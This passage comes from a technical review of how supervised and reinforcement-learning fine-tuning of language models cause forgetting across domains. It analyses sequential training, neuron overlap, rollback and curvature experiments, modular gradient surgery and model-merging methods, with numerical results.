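Two later studies challenge the idea that on-policy data is the deciding factor. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small student models to imitate larger teachers. They varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers, and repeated the comparison with two loss functions and two learning rates.

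At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, and 85 to 90 percent of the weights stayed within 10⁻⁶ of their starting values. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, performance fell by 11 to 14 points, and only 52 to 60 percent of the weights stayed that close. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers made much less difference. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers gave updates at least as sparse as training on the student's own.

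Sparse updates therefore occurred alongside low forgetting, but the learning rate controlled both, so the same association would appear even if sparsity did not protect against forgetting. The training used distillation, which gives the student guidance on every token, so the balance may be different in RL.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited the experiment where Chen and colleagues found the most forgetting, which was SFT of Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and a different batch size, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the new task with essentially no loss on other tasks. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when using SFT on the model's own answers, but it reduced learning as well as forgetting. The outcome seems to depend on the combination of settings.

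Joshi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on science and then on tool use, a setup similar to the four-task sequence. With aggressive settings in the second stage, SFT reached 64 percent on tool use but forgot much of the science. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it learned tool use and kept the science about as well as an on-policy method designed to prevent forgetting.

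This makes it hard to know what caused the collapse of sequential SFT in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. The SFT runs used a higher learning rate than the RL runs, and their data and objective were also different. The source of the SFT answers may matter too. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like the large model's. Repeating the four-task sequence with SFT at several learning rates, and comparing runs that learned equally well, would show how much of the conflict comes from SFT itself and how much from the size of its steps.

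## Mathematics lost and recovered in a four-domain training sequence

Zhu and colleagues used RL to train a model on four tasks in turn, and it improved at all of them. Ding and colleagues ran a similar sequence, but their model lost all its gains from the mathematics stage.

Training started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already reasons at length before answering, and covered code, mathematics, question answering (QA) and creative writing, in that order. Each stage used GRPO on 5,120 examples, with eight answers per prompt, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no KL penalty. The checkpoint kept from each stage was the one that did best on validation problems from that stage's domain. Programs scored the code, mathematics and QA answers, and another language model judged the writing.

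| Tested on | Base | After code | After mathematics | After QA | After writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| QA | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
| Writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |

Mathematics performance fell by 6.59 points during the QA stage and by another 2.24 during creative writing, which together exceed the 6.86 points gained during the mathematics stage. Ding and colleagues ran each stage once, so differences of about a point could be chance, but the model got worse on all five mathematics benchmarks.

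Losses can be much larger than this. *ACLArena (2026)* also trains a model in stages. The model's mathematics score fell from 25.83 after the mathematics stage to 23.33 after training on search and 6.04 after training on e-commerce. A further stage raised it only to 10.21.

A domain's effect on the mathematics score depended on the model's earlier training. QA training raised the score from 43.19 to 55.31 when applied directly to the base model, but lowered it when applied after the mathematics stage. Creative writing training lowered the score when it followed QA, but when it directly followed mathematics, the score was 67.16, slightly above the 66.84 of a model trained on mathematics alone.

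The training order also mattered. When the model trained on QA first and mathematics second, it scored 65.33 in mathematics, and its QA score fell by only 0.31 points. But QA training had raised that score by just 2.67 points, so the drop was about 12 percent of the gain over the base model. When QA came later, mathematics lost 28 percent of its gain.

### Sparse changes and near-zero cosines

In models trained on a single domain, 77 to 89 percent of the weights moved by less than 10⁻⁷ and by less than a thousandth of their size. For BF16 weights, this test is close to checking whether the values are identical. By the same test, the QA stage left 84.0 percent of the weights unchanged, so an update that changes only about a sixth of the weights can seriously damage performance in another domain.

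The stages also changed many of the same weights. Code training changed 22.4 percent of them, and the later stages changed 12.8, 16.0 and 11.7 percent. If each stage had changed weights at random, about half of all weights would have ended with new values, but only 26.6 percent did. Some weights may have changed and then changed back, but that would also mean at least two stages changed the same weight.

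Ding and colleagues trained another copy of the model on all four domains at once. The cosine between its whole-model gradients for mathematics and QA stayed near zero, which gave little sign of conflict. They then computed the cosine separately for each attention module, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP module, which processes tokens one at a time. The gradients persistently conflicted in some modules and persistently agreed in others, although most of these cosines were also small.

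These gradients come from joint training, which ended with a mathematics score of 64.80. They don't show how the two domains' gradients were related at the end of the mathematics stage, just before QA training lowered the mathematics score.

Strong help and harm between individual prompts can also cancel out in such averages. In *Harmony in Diversity*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that during RL on a mixture of five domains, the helpful and harmful first-order effects between prompts were both sizeable, but their total stayed close to zero.

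### Most-changed and most-active neurons

Ding and colleagues then looked for where the domains overlap inside the model. They defined a neuron as one intermediate channel of an MLP module, together with its input and output weights.

In each layer, a domain's most-changed neurons are the 10% whose weights moved furthest when the base model trained on that domain alone. Its most-active neurons are the 10% with the largest average activation while the model processes text from that domain, whether or not training changed them.

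To compare two domains' sets, they used the Jaccard coefficient, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the most-changed neurons, J was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, which the paper describes as weak overlap. But chance alone gives a J of only about 0.05, because two random sets that each contain 10 percent of the neurons share, on average, 1 percent of all neurons and together cover 19 percent. For sets of equal size, the fraction of one set that also belongs to the other is 2J/(1 + J), which is easier to interpret than J.

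| Neurons compared | Jaccard overlap | Share of one set also in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | 0.05 | 10% |
| Most-changed, any two domains | Below 0.19 | Below 32% |
| Most-active, writing and another domain | 0.26–0.30 | 42–46% |
| Most-active, mathematics and QA | 0.515 | 68% |

Two domains may therefore share up to three times as many of their most-changed neurons as expected by chance. The overlap is low in absolute terms, but that isn't good evidence that training on different domains changes separate parts of the model.

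Mathematics and QA overlapped more in their most-active neurons than any other pair of domains. Ding and colleagues infer that QA training harms mathematics by changing neurons that the model uses for both, including neurons that mathematics training hardly changed. The five-weight example showed how such harm can occur even when two updates share no weights.

However, performance in a domain does not necessarily depend on the neurons that are most active in it. Some neurons may be highly active on almost any text, which would explain why even creative writing shares more than 40 percent of its most-active neurons with each of the other domains. The match between overlap and damage also depends mainly on one large loss, in mathematics.

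Nearly all (97.4 percent) of the neurons that changed strongly in two domains were also among the most active in both. This follows partly from the network's structure. The gradient on a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, so highly active neurons tend to receive larger gradients.

### The direction of the changes

Training on two domains can change the same neuron in compatible or opposed ways. For the neurons that changed most in both domains, Ding and colleagues computed the cosine between the two sets of weight changes, then averaged it within each layer.

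For code and mathematics, the average was positive throughout the model, and code training had raised the mathematics score by 16 points. For mathematics and QA, the average was negative in layers 3 to 6 and positive in layers 14 to 21. They conclude that direction, more than overlap, distinguishes domains that help each other from those that do harm.

These cosines may not explain the loss, because they compare models that each trained on one domain from the base model, and QA training from that starting point raised the mathematics score by 12 points. QA training therefore helped mathematics even with the opposed changes in layers 3 to 6. Those changes could have become harmful once the model had trained on mathematics, but testing this would require an intervention.

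### Splitting the damage into parts

Before intervening, Ding and colleagues extended the formula given earlier, in which the change in the mathematics loss has a slope term and a curvature term. Let δ be the whole QA update. If someone undoes part of it, v, and leaves the rest, r, then δ = v + r and

change in loss = g·δ + ½vᵀHv + vᵀHr + ½rᵀHr

As before, g is the gradient of the mathematics loss at the end of the mathematics stage, and H is the curvature of that loss averaged along the straight line from there to the end of the QA stage. The average gives most weight to the start of the line and none to the end.

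The term vᵀHr is the interaction between the two parts. In the earlier example, two weight changes each did 0.005 of damage alone but 0.02 together, so the interaction accounts for the other 0.01. Undoing either change would leave only the other's 0.005, repairing three quarters of the damage.

A rollback that repairs much of the damage therefore doesn't show that the damage was only in the weights it restored. The interaction could also be negative, in which case the undone changes were partly offsetting harm from the other changes. Ding and colleagues did not measure how much each term contributed to the loss of mathematics.

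### Undoing part of the QA update

They tested the effect of a rollback directly. They scored each MLP neuron by multiplying three numbers:

- A, how active the neuron is on both mathematics and QA
- M, how far QA training moved its weights
- C, how strongly the QA change opposed the mathematics change, with a score of zero if the two agreed

They then reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values from before the QA stage, without further training. The budget is the share of neurons they reset, and recovery is the share of the 6.59-point drop in mathematics that the reset restored.

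| Selected by | Budget | Mathematics | Recovery | Change in QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | – | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| Random | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| A × M | 1.3% | 60.53 | 9.6% | +0.04 |
| A × C | 1.3% | 60.55 | 9.9% | −0.05 |
| M × C | 1.3% | 61.11 | 18.3% | +0.04 |
| A × M × C | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| A alone | 1.3% | 61.00 | 16.6% | +0.04 |
| M alone | 1.3% | 60.82 | 13.9% | +0.08 |
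| C alone | 1.3% | 60.98 | 16.3% | +0.03 |
| MLP and attention combined | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |

Every scored selection improved mathematics and the random selection did not, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters. It's much less clear which score matters. Each score alone did better than A × M or A × C, which would be odd if all three scores added useful information. The random reset changed mathematics by 0.4 points, so differences of that size between the selections may be noise.

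How the budget is distributed across layers may also matter. Ranking neurons by activity alone, but selecting as many in each layer as the full score did, raised recovery from 16.6 to 20.4 percent, the same as with the full score.

The rollback with the larger budget also used a different selection method, which included attention weights and scored them only by the size and direction of their changes. The rise from 20.4 to 57.4 percent therefore can't be attributed to the budget alone. Ding and colleagues report that the combined method recovered more than resetting MLP neurons alone at a similar budget.

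They don't report the accuracy of a random rollback at 9.8 percent, which would be the most useful comparison. A rough calculation suggests that the selected changes did carry more than their share of the damage. If the harm grew with the square of the update's length, shrinking the whole QA update by 9.8 percent would recover

1 − 0.902² ≈ 19%

of the loss, about a third of what the rollback recovered. Nor did the selection simply undo more movement. The squared length of the selected changes was 0.058, compared with 0.048 and 0.050 for two random selections with matching numbers of units.

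QA lost only 0.13 of the 1.81 points it had gained during its stage, so most of that gain did not depend on the changes that hurt mathematics. Resetting about a tenth of the units repaired more than half of the damage to mathematics, which is some of the most direct evidence for the concentration view. But a tenth of the units is far more than a few weights, and over 40 percent of the damage remained. The experiment also treats each domain as a whole, so it doesn't show whether particular QA prompts caused the harm or which mathematics problems the model lost and regained.

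### Curvature along the selected changes

If the selected changes caused damage through curvature, the mathematics loss should curve more sharply along them than along random changes. Ding and colleagues tested this by moving the weights slightly forwards and backwards along the changes that the 9.8 percent rollback had undone, and measuring the difference in the mathematics gradient between the two positions. The table gives the curvature in thousandths, adjusted for the length of each set of changes. One random set matched the selected set layer by layer, and the other matched only its total numbers of MLP and attention units.

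| Checkpoint | Selected changes | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of mathematics stage | +3.23 | +0.72 | +0.43 |
| QA step 150 | +17.2 | +13.4 | +7.77 |
| QA step 300 (start of writing stage) | −8.69 | +7.47 | +4.35 |
| QA step 450 | −4.28 | −1.00 | −0.73 |

At the end of the mathematics stage, curvature along the selected changes was 4.5 and 7.4 times as high as along the random ones. With a smaller test movement, the estimate for the selected changes halved to 1.58, and the ratios fell to 4.0 and 5.1. Curvature was still higher along the selected changes, but its size is uncertain.

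By step 150 of QA training, the ratios had shrunk to 1.3 and 2.2, and by step 300 the curvature along the selected changes was negative. The starting ratios therefore don't hold for the whole path. The damage formula uses the average curvature along the straight line between the two models. These measurements don't provide that average because training may not follow that line.

For a rough estimate, suppose that steps 0, 150 and 300 were evenly spaced along the line. The formula's weights would then give an average curvature of about 12.5 for the selected changes, compared with 9.2 and 5.3 for the random ones. The negative value at step 300 would not affect the average because the end of the line has zero weight. The selected changes would still be more harmful than random ones of the same length, but only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.

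### A short mathematics refresh

More training on mathematics recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Starting from the final model, Ding and colleagues trained on mathematics alone for 135 steps, which raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. Code and QA rose slightly, to 51.05 and 62.49, and creative writing fell from 86.52 to 85.96. One mathematics benchmark had also been used to choose checkpoints, but the result was similar without it.

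| Training | Mathematics | Code | QA | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 |
| Sequence, then mathematics | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 |
| Sequence, then all four domains | 63.54 | 51.09 | 62.56 | 86.08 | 65.82 |
| All four domains together | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 |

The refresh on all four domains lasted 150 steps, but only some of its prompts were mathematics, which probably explains why mathematics recovered less. Scores on the other three domains were slightly higher after this refresh.

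Ding and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a refresh might work quickly. Under plain gradient descent with step size α, a displacement in a direction with curvature μ shrinks by a fraction αμ at each step. Ten steps leave 35 percent of the displacement if αμ is 0.1, but 99 percent if it is 0.001. Gradient descent therefore repairs displacements fastest in sharply curved directions, where they do the most harm.

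The full result is an upper limit on the remaining displacement and assumes positive curvature throughout the relevant part of the model. That assumption was not verified, and the negative curvature measured late in QA training makes it less secure. The RL runs also used an adaptive optimizer instead of plain gradient descent.

The refresh raised the mathematics score somewhat faster than the original stage did, gaining 8.38 points in 135 steps compared with 6.86 points in 180. Most of the recovery came early, which is consistent with the ability still being largely intact, but ordinary relearning could account for much of it. Comparing the two learning curves from equal starting scores would help separate these explanations.

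A longer refresh of one domain can reduce performance in another. When Ding and colleagues returned to training on code after the mathematics stage, code performance improved early with little effect on mathematics, but mathematics performance declined more noticeably as training continued.

They also repeated part of the sequence with Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from another family. Its mathematics score rose from 40.15 to 48.14 during mathematics training, fell to 47.56 after QA training, and reached 48.76 after a 45-step refresh. The QA score barely changed during the refresh. The drop of 0.58 points, from a single run, only weakly confirms the much larger loss in Qwen.

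### Modular gradient surgery

A refresh repairs interference after it happens. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent it while training a model on several domains together. They applied the gradient surgery described earlier separately to each module, such as one layer's attention or MLP weights.

Where the gradients of domains A and B conflict within a module, the method replaces A's gradient there with

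new g(A) = g(A) − [g(A)·g(B) / ‖g(B)‖²] g(B)

It does the same for B, using A's original gradient, then adds the two results.

For example, a module with two weights might have gradients g(A) = (3, 1) and g(B) = (−1, 1), whose inner product is −2. Adding them gives (2, 2), and a small step in that direction raises A's objective at a rate of 8 and B's at a rate of 0. Surgery changes the gradients to (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2), which add up to (1.6, 3.2). A small step in this new direction still raises A's objective at a rate of 8, and now raises B's at a rate of 1.6.

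If the two domains agree strongly enough in the rest of the model, the inner product of their full gradients is positive and whole-model surgery does not correct this conflict. If the inner product is negative, whole-model surgery changes the gradients everywhere, including in modules where the domains agree. Applying surgery to each module separately avoids both problems, although conflicts among the millions of weights in a module can still cancel out.

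Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat. In a further experiment, they added instruction following. A separate model scored the chat answers. The table shows average scores over tests of mathematics, chat, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model and training domains | Plain mixing | Whole-model surgery | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
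| Llama, two domains | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, two domains | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, three domains | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen, three domains | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

With two domains, modular surgery beat plain mixing by 4.3 and 4.5 points, but whole-model surgery by only 0.1 and 0.7. With three domains, working module by module had a larger advantage over whole-model surgery, at 2.3 and 2.0 points.

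Most of the two-domain gain was in chat, which rose from 23.4 to 32.8 for Llama and from 38.0 to 50.6 for Qwen. Mathematics fell by about a point for Llama and rose by about a point for Qwen. Part of the benefit may come from rebalancing the domains, because surgery tends to help the domain with the smaller gradient, as it helped B in the example. A baseline that evened out the scale of the two domains' scores raised Qwen's average to 41.9, an increase about a third as large as the gain from modular surgery.

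Cai and colleagues also applied surgery to all modules except those of one type. Leaving out the layer-normalisation weights, which are very few, greatly reduced performance in both mathematics and chat. This would fit the concentration view, but it is hard to reconcile with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that RL barely changes the stored values of these weights. Repeated runs would show whether the drop is real.

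In Cai and colleagues' sequential runs, Qwen scored 47.9 on chat after chat training alone, but only 38.3 if it had trained on mathematics first. The mathematics stage had made the model's answers less varied, which the researchers think left it less able to explore during chat training. A before-and-after comparison would miss this interference, because the model gained less from chat training rather than losing chat ability it already had.

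Other groups found smaller or less consistent benefits from modular surgery. Yu, Luo and colleagues compared it with GRPO in five domains, averaging over three seeds. Modular surgery raised the average score by 1.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.2 for Qwen3-8B, about as much as scores varied between seeds. It added 2.6 points for a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model and lowered a Llama model's score by 0.3.

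Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested surgery on four domains in *One Step, One Lead*. Average accuracy rose from 43.0 to 45.6 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B but fell from 35.1 to 32.7 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base, where accuracy on code dropped from 21.2 to 8.8 percent. For the smaller model, adding a light KL penalty to GRPO worked better than surgery, with an average of 37.0 percent.

They also checked whether gradient conflict predicts damage. In each of 32 trials, they trained Qwen3-4B for one step on two mathematics prompts and then for one step on two chat prompts. They measured how much the chat step lowered the probability of the model's earlier answers to other mathematics prompts. The correlation with this damage was −0.19 for conflict between the two whole gradients and −0.22 for conflict measured module by module. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero, and a useful predictor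 would have a positive one.

A better measure was how far the chat step raised token probabilities that the mathematics step had just lowered. Its correlation was 0.40, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.69. This measure compares the updates' effects on the model's outputs, so it includes the influence of the optimizer and curvature.

These trials are closer to the level of individual prompts than the four-domain sequence is, but Lin and colleagues trained only the model's last block and output layer, about 2.5 percent of its weights. Some of the mathematics answers may also have been wrong, and making wrong answers less likely isn't harmful. Even so, the weak correlations make it uncertain whether modular surgery works by removing harmful conflicts. Applying the same projections to randomly chosen modules, while keeping the balance between domains fixed, would test that explanation.

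## Merging separately trained reinforcement-learning models

Merging combines separately trained models once, after training has finished, by doing arithmetic on their weights, whereas joint training combines the gradients for different domains at every step. Merging needs no further training, so it takes little compute to put several skills into one model. It also tests the separation view, because if sparse updates don't interfere with each other, adding two of them should produce a model with both sets of gains.

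### Averaging, adding and voting

Merging combines task vectors, the changes from the base weights to the fine-tuned ones. For two models with task vectors δᴬ and δᴮ and the same base weights θ⁰, the simplest merges are

merged weights = θ⁰ + λ(δᴬ + δᴮ)

Setting λ to 1 adds the two updates, and setting it to ½ averages them. With N models, λ = 1/N gives the average. Researchers often try several values and keep the one that works best.

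TIES, the sign-voting method described earlier, typically keeps only the largest 20 percent of the changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. The table shows the results for three weights, in thousandths, assuming that TIES keeps all the changes.

| Change in A | Change in B | Average | Sum | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
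| +4 | 0 | +2 | +4 | +4 |
| +2 | +4 | +3 | +6 | +3 |
| +3 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

Averaging two models halves the change to any weight that only one run changed, even though the other run made no conflicting change. The merged model may lose part of a skill because it received only half of the update, and this can look like interference. Adding the updates or merging them with TIES keeps such changes at full size.

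### Public RL models that merged badly

Wu, Li and colleagues merged pairs of public models that different groups had trained with RLVR from the same base. The table gives percent accuracy for one pair derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SAR-Merging is the researchers' own method, explained below.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.97 | 71.48 |
| First parent (Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL) | 87.33 | 72.54 |
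| Second parent (Oat-Zero) | 90.82 | 80.06 |
| Average | 82.41 | 63.02 |
| Sum | 78.69 | 54.28 |
| TIES | 74.90 | 55.04 |
| SAR-Merging | 86.59 | 70.78 |

The averaged model did worse than the base model on both tests, although each of its parent models had improved on the base. Merged models from two other pairs with the same base also scored below it on MATH, at 63.34 and 60.84 percent.

A pair of SFT models from this base seemed to merge much better, though on MATH averaging may have done little more than reduce the damage SFT had done to one parent. Averaging them gave 94.16 percent on GSM8K, well above the parents' 86.80 and 86.17. On MATH, the merged model scored 71.92 percent, 13.39 points above the parents' mean but only slightly above the base's 71.48. The mean was low because the damaged parent scored 45.54 percent, while the other scored 71.52. For a pair of 1.5-billion-weight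 SFT models, all the merging methods scored below the parents' mean on MATH.

Wu, Li and colleagues call the failure of RL merges a "sparsity curse". They argue that independent runs find nearly orthogonal "shortcuts", which break when combined. But of the three pairs of 7-billion-weight RL models, the sparsest didn't lose the most from merging. Its models had 85.7 and 76.7 percent of weights unchanged, and their average scored 13.3 points below the parents' mean on MATH. The drop was 18.0 points for the least sparse pair, which had 76.7 and 46.5 percent unchanged.

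They also looked for fragility in the models' internal activations on GSM8K problems. They reduced the activations of two 1.5-billion-weight parents and their average to two dimensions, then estimated the combined density of the three models' activations. The merged RL model was centred where the log density had positive curvature (0.139), so it was not on a peak. The merged SFT model was on a ridge, with negative curvature (−0.065). However, one of the RL parents also had positive curvature (0.027), so this measure doesn't separate working models from those broken by merging.

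### Overlap and sign in a mathematics-and-code pair

The most detailed overlap figures are for two 1.5-billion-weight models, DeepScaleR, trained on mathematics, and DeepCoder, trained on code. Both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Of all the weights, 18.45 percent changed in both models, 15.41 percent in only one and 66.12 percent in neither. The 18.45 percent includes the 1.92 percent of all weights that changed in opposite directions.

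DeepScaleR left 77.36 percent of its weights unchanged and DeepCoder 70.30 percent, so they changed 22.64 and 29.70 percent. If the changes were independent, the share of weights changed by both would be

0.2264 × 0.2970 ≈ 6.7%

Of the weights that changed in the mathematics model, 81 percent also changed in the code model, about 2.7 times the 30 percent expected by chance. Training on mathematics and training on code therefore didn't change separate sets of weights.

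The signs mostly agree. Only 1.92/18.45, or about 10 percent, of the shared changes point in opposite directions, while independent signs would give half. This is hard to reconcile with nearly orthogonal updates. If every changed weight had moved by the same amount, the cosine between the two task vectors would be the share of weights on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree, divided by the geometric mean of the shares they changed:

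(16.53 − 1.92) / √(22.64 × 29.70) ≈ 0.56

The true cosine depends on the sizes of the changes, but it would be near zero only if the few opposed changes were much larger than the rest.

Wu, Li and colleagues reported near-zero cosines for other pairs, including the 7-billion-weight pair in the table above. In that pair, 11.53 percent of weights changed in both models, about 3.5 times the chance level, and 5.60 percent changed in opposite directions. The opposite changes make up 49 percent of the shared changes, almost exactly the share expected if the signs were independent, and the same formula puts the cosine at about 0.02. The cosine is therefore near zero because the agreements and disagreements cancelled, not because the two runs changed different weights. Either real conflict between the runs or noise could produce this pattern.

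Part of the difference between the pairs may come from how the models were trained. Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* describes a recipe that borrows from the one the same group developed for DeepScaleR. Both recipes raised the limit on answer length in stages, so both updates may include a common adjustment for longer reasoning.

Shared ancestry can also lower conflict. Among the mathematics models, DeepScaleR and E1-Math had the least conflict, with 0.56 percent of weights changing in opposite directions, compared with 6.48 and 6.84 percent for the other two pairs. Wu, Li and colleagues cite this as evidence that merging is easier when conflict is low. But Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* that they trained E1-Math from DeepScaleR for only 200 more steps, so its task vector contains DeepScaleR's whole update. The low conflict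 in this pair is therefore weak evidence about how independent runs combine.

### Keeping the more sensitive change

Wu, Li and colleagues' remedy, SAR-Merging, concentrates on the weights that the two models changed in opposite directions. It estimates each model's diagonal Fisher, the measure of sensitivity described earlier, on a small set of problems. For weight i, the merged change is then

- δᵢᴬ + δᵢᴮ, if the two changes don't have opposite signs
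- the change from the model with the higher Fisher value for that weight, if they do

Next, the method takes the smaller half of the changes that only one model made and discards a random fifth of them. It multiplies the rest of that half by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 to keep the expected total the same.

For one pair of 7-billion-weight models, SAR-Merging raised MATH accuracy from 63.02 percent with averaging to 70.78 percent, which is still only about the level of the base model. The other two 7-billion-weight pairs scored below the base on MATH after SAR-Merging. The method did better on the smaller mathematics models, where all three merged models scored between 58 and 60 percent on MATH, compared with 33.92 percent for the base.

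An ablation on the 7-billion-weight pair removed one step at a time.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.59 | 70.78 |
| Without enlarging the survivors | 85.31 | 68.42 |
| Without random discarding | 84.76 | 67.84 |
| Without the sensitivity rule | 82.94 | 63.52 |

Removing the sensitivity rule reduced performance the most, to a level close to that of plain averaging. This favours the concentration view, since the rule acts on only 5.60 percent of the weights. But that is still about 400 million weights, and the ablation lacks a control that picks one of the two opposed changes at random. Equal and opposite changes cancel when added, whereas keeping either one preserves at least one model's change. Random picking might therefore recover much of the lost performance without using sensitivity.

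The result for the mathematics-and-code pair is more striking. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the two parent models scored 32.92 and 36.58 percent. Adding their task vectors gave 11.58 percent, while SAR-Merging gave 30.94 percent, even though its sensitivity rule applied to only 1.92 percent of the weights. The comparison is fair only if both methods used the same λ, which Wu, Li and colleagues don't report.

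### Dilution, recipes and odd scores

Some of the poor results could be due to dilution, since averaging two models halves each one's update. Averaging DeepScaleR with another mathematics model, RLinf-math, gave 47.34 percent on MATH, above the base model's 33.92 but below the parents' 52.84 and 67.50. Halving the updates might well produce a score in that range even if they didn't conflict.

The weakening of each update by averaging explains the result less well for the 7-billion-weight pair, whose average scored below the base model. Halving two helpful updates should lose only some of their gains, unless a half-strength update is harmful by itself. Testing each parent's update alone at half strength would settle this. If Oat-Zero's halved update also scored about 63 percent, the damage would not come from combining the models. Addition and TIES don't halve the changes that only one model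 made, yet they did even worse than averaging.

The 7-billion-weight parent models were trained with three different RL algorithms, and public models may also differ in training length, data, prompt wording and answer format. A merged model could fail because it mixes incompatible ways of presenting an answer, even if it can still do the mathematics.

Several scores for the smaller models suggest that the evaluation itself affected the results:

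- The code model solved 57.32 percent of MATH but only 4.76 percent of GSM8K, which is much easier.
- Agentica reports 73.0 percent for the code model on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, where Wu, Li and colleagues found 36.58.
- The model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* lists 87.8 percent on MATH500, a sample of MATH problems, and 82.8 for the base. Wu, Li and colleagues found 52.84 and 33.92 on MATH.
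- Averaging DeepScaleR with RLinf-math and averaging it with E1-Math gave identical scores on both tests, 55.64 and 47.34 percent, which may be a copying error.

A tight limit on answer length could account for some of these differences. Agentica found that a 14-billion-weight version of DeepCoder scored 57.9 with a limit of 32,000 tokens but 45.6 with 16,000. The results for E1-Math, which Xu and colleagues trained to reason briefly, also fit this explanation. It scored 35.0 percent on a set of competition problems, compared with DeepScaleR's 41.0, but beat DeepScaleR by 10 points on MATH in the merging experiments, as one would expect if those experiments cut off long answers.

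Halving the weight changes unique to the code model can't easily explain why merging its pair failed either. DeepScaleR had none of those changes, yet it scored 32.92 percent on HumanEval, while the averaged model scored 15.24 percent. The base and parent scores for the 7-billion-weight pair look more ordinary, so that pair's failure is harder to dismiss.

### Merges of models trained under one recipe

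Two controlled experiments had much better results. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models for mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use. It used GRPO with the same settings for 300 steps per model, starting once from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and once from Qwen3-8B. *To Mix or To Merge* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) covered the same five domains with 400 steps each, starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights that had already been through SFT.

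The table gives average scores over eight tests for Wu, Yang and colleagues and nine for Wang and colleagues. The row for separate models uses each model's scores only on its own domain.

| Model | Wu, Yang and colleagues, 4B | Wu, Yang and colleagues, 8B | Wang and colleagues, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| Separate models | 63.9 | 53.8 | 60.2 |
| Average | 58.7 | 43.9 | 53.7 |
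| Scaled sum | 63.7 | 53.7 | 60.2 |
| TIES | 61.7 | 49.0 | 61.0 |

Wu, Yang and colleagues merged five task vectors by averaging them, which multiplies their sum by λ = 0.2, and by a scaled sum with λ = 0.6. Both merges move the weights in the same direction, with the same agreements and conflicts between vectors, but the scaled sum moves them three times as far. In the 8-billion-weight model, the average kept 16 percent of the gain from separate training and the scaled sum kept 99 percent. Most of the loss from averaging therefore came from dilution, meaning that the merged update was too small, rather than from conflict between the vectors.

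Even the scaled sum kept only 57 and 66 percent of the gain on IFBench, a test of instruction following. That is about what one would expect from applying 60 percent of the instruction-following update if the other updates added nothing. On mathematics, the merged model did better than the model trained separately on mathematics, probably because training on science and code also helps.

A larger λ isn't always safe. As λ rose from 0.3 to 1.0 in the 8-billion-weight model, average answer length grew from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens. The share of answers containing a reasoning trace, which the prompt format was meant to prevent, rose from almost zero to about 66 percent. Even at λ = 0.6, the merged model wrote longer answers than the separate models, and the extra length may have contributed to its score.

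These experiments also show that a small cosine between two updates is weak evidence about whether they interfere. In a middle layer, the cosine between the mathematics and science updates was 0.022 for the smaller model and 0.051 for the larger one. These values are small but well above chance, which would give about 0.0001 for a layer of the smaller model, with its roughly 100 million weights. Training on either domain also improved the other.

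All pairs of updates involving instruction following or tool use had cosines of at most 0.0023 in magnitude. Yet training the 4-billion-weight model on instruction following alone lowered its tool-use score from 63.9 to 54.1. An update can therefore seriously harm performance on another task even when it is nearly orthogonal to that task's update. The merged model scored 71.8 on tool use, almost as high as the separately trained tool-use model's 72.2, so the harm mostly disappeared in the merge.

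### Which differences could explain the disagreement

Overlap can't explain why some merges worked and others failed, because the runs in both groups shared far more changed weights than chance predicts. Wang and colleagues found that each run changed about 30 percent of the weights. In one middle layer, the Jaccard coefficient for pairs of runs was between 0.45 and 0.48, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Over the whole model, the coefficient is 0.44 for the failed 7-billion-weight pair and 0.54 for the mathematics-and-code pair.

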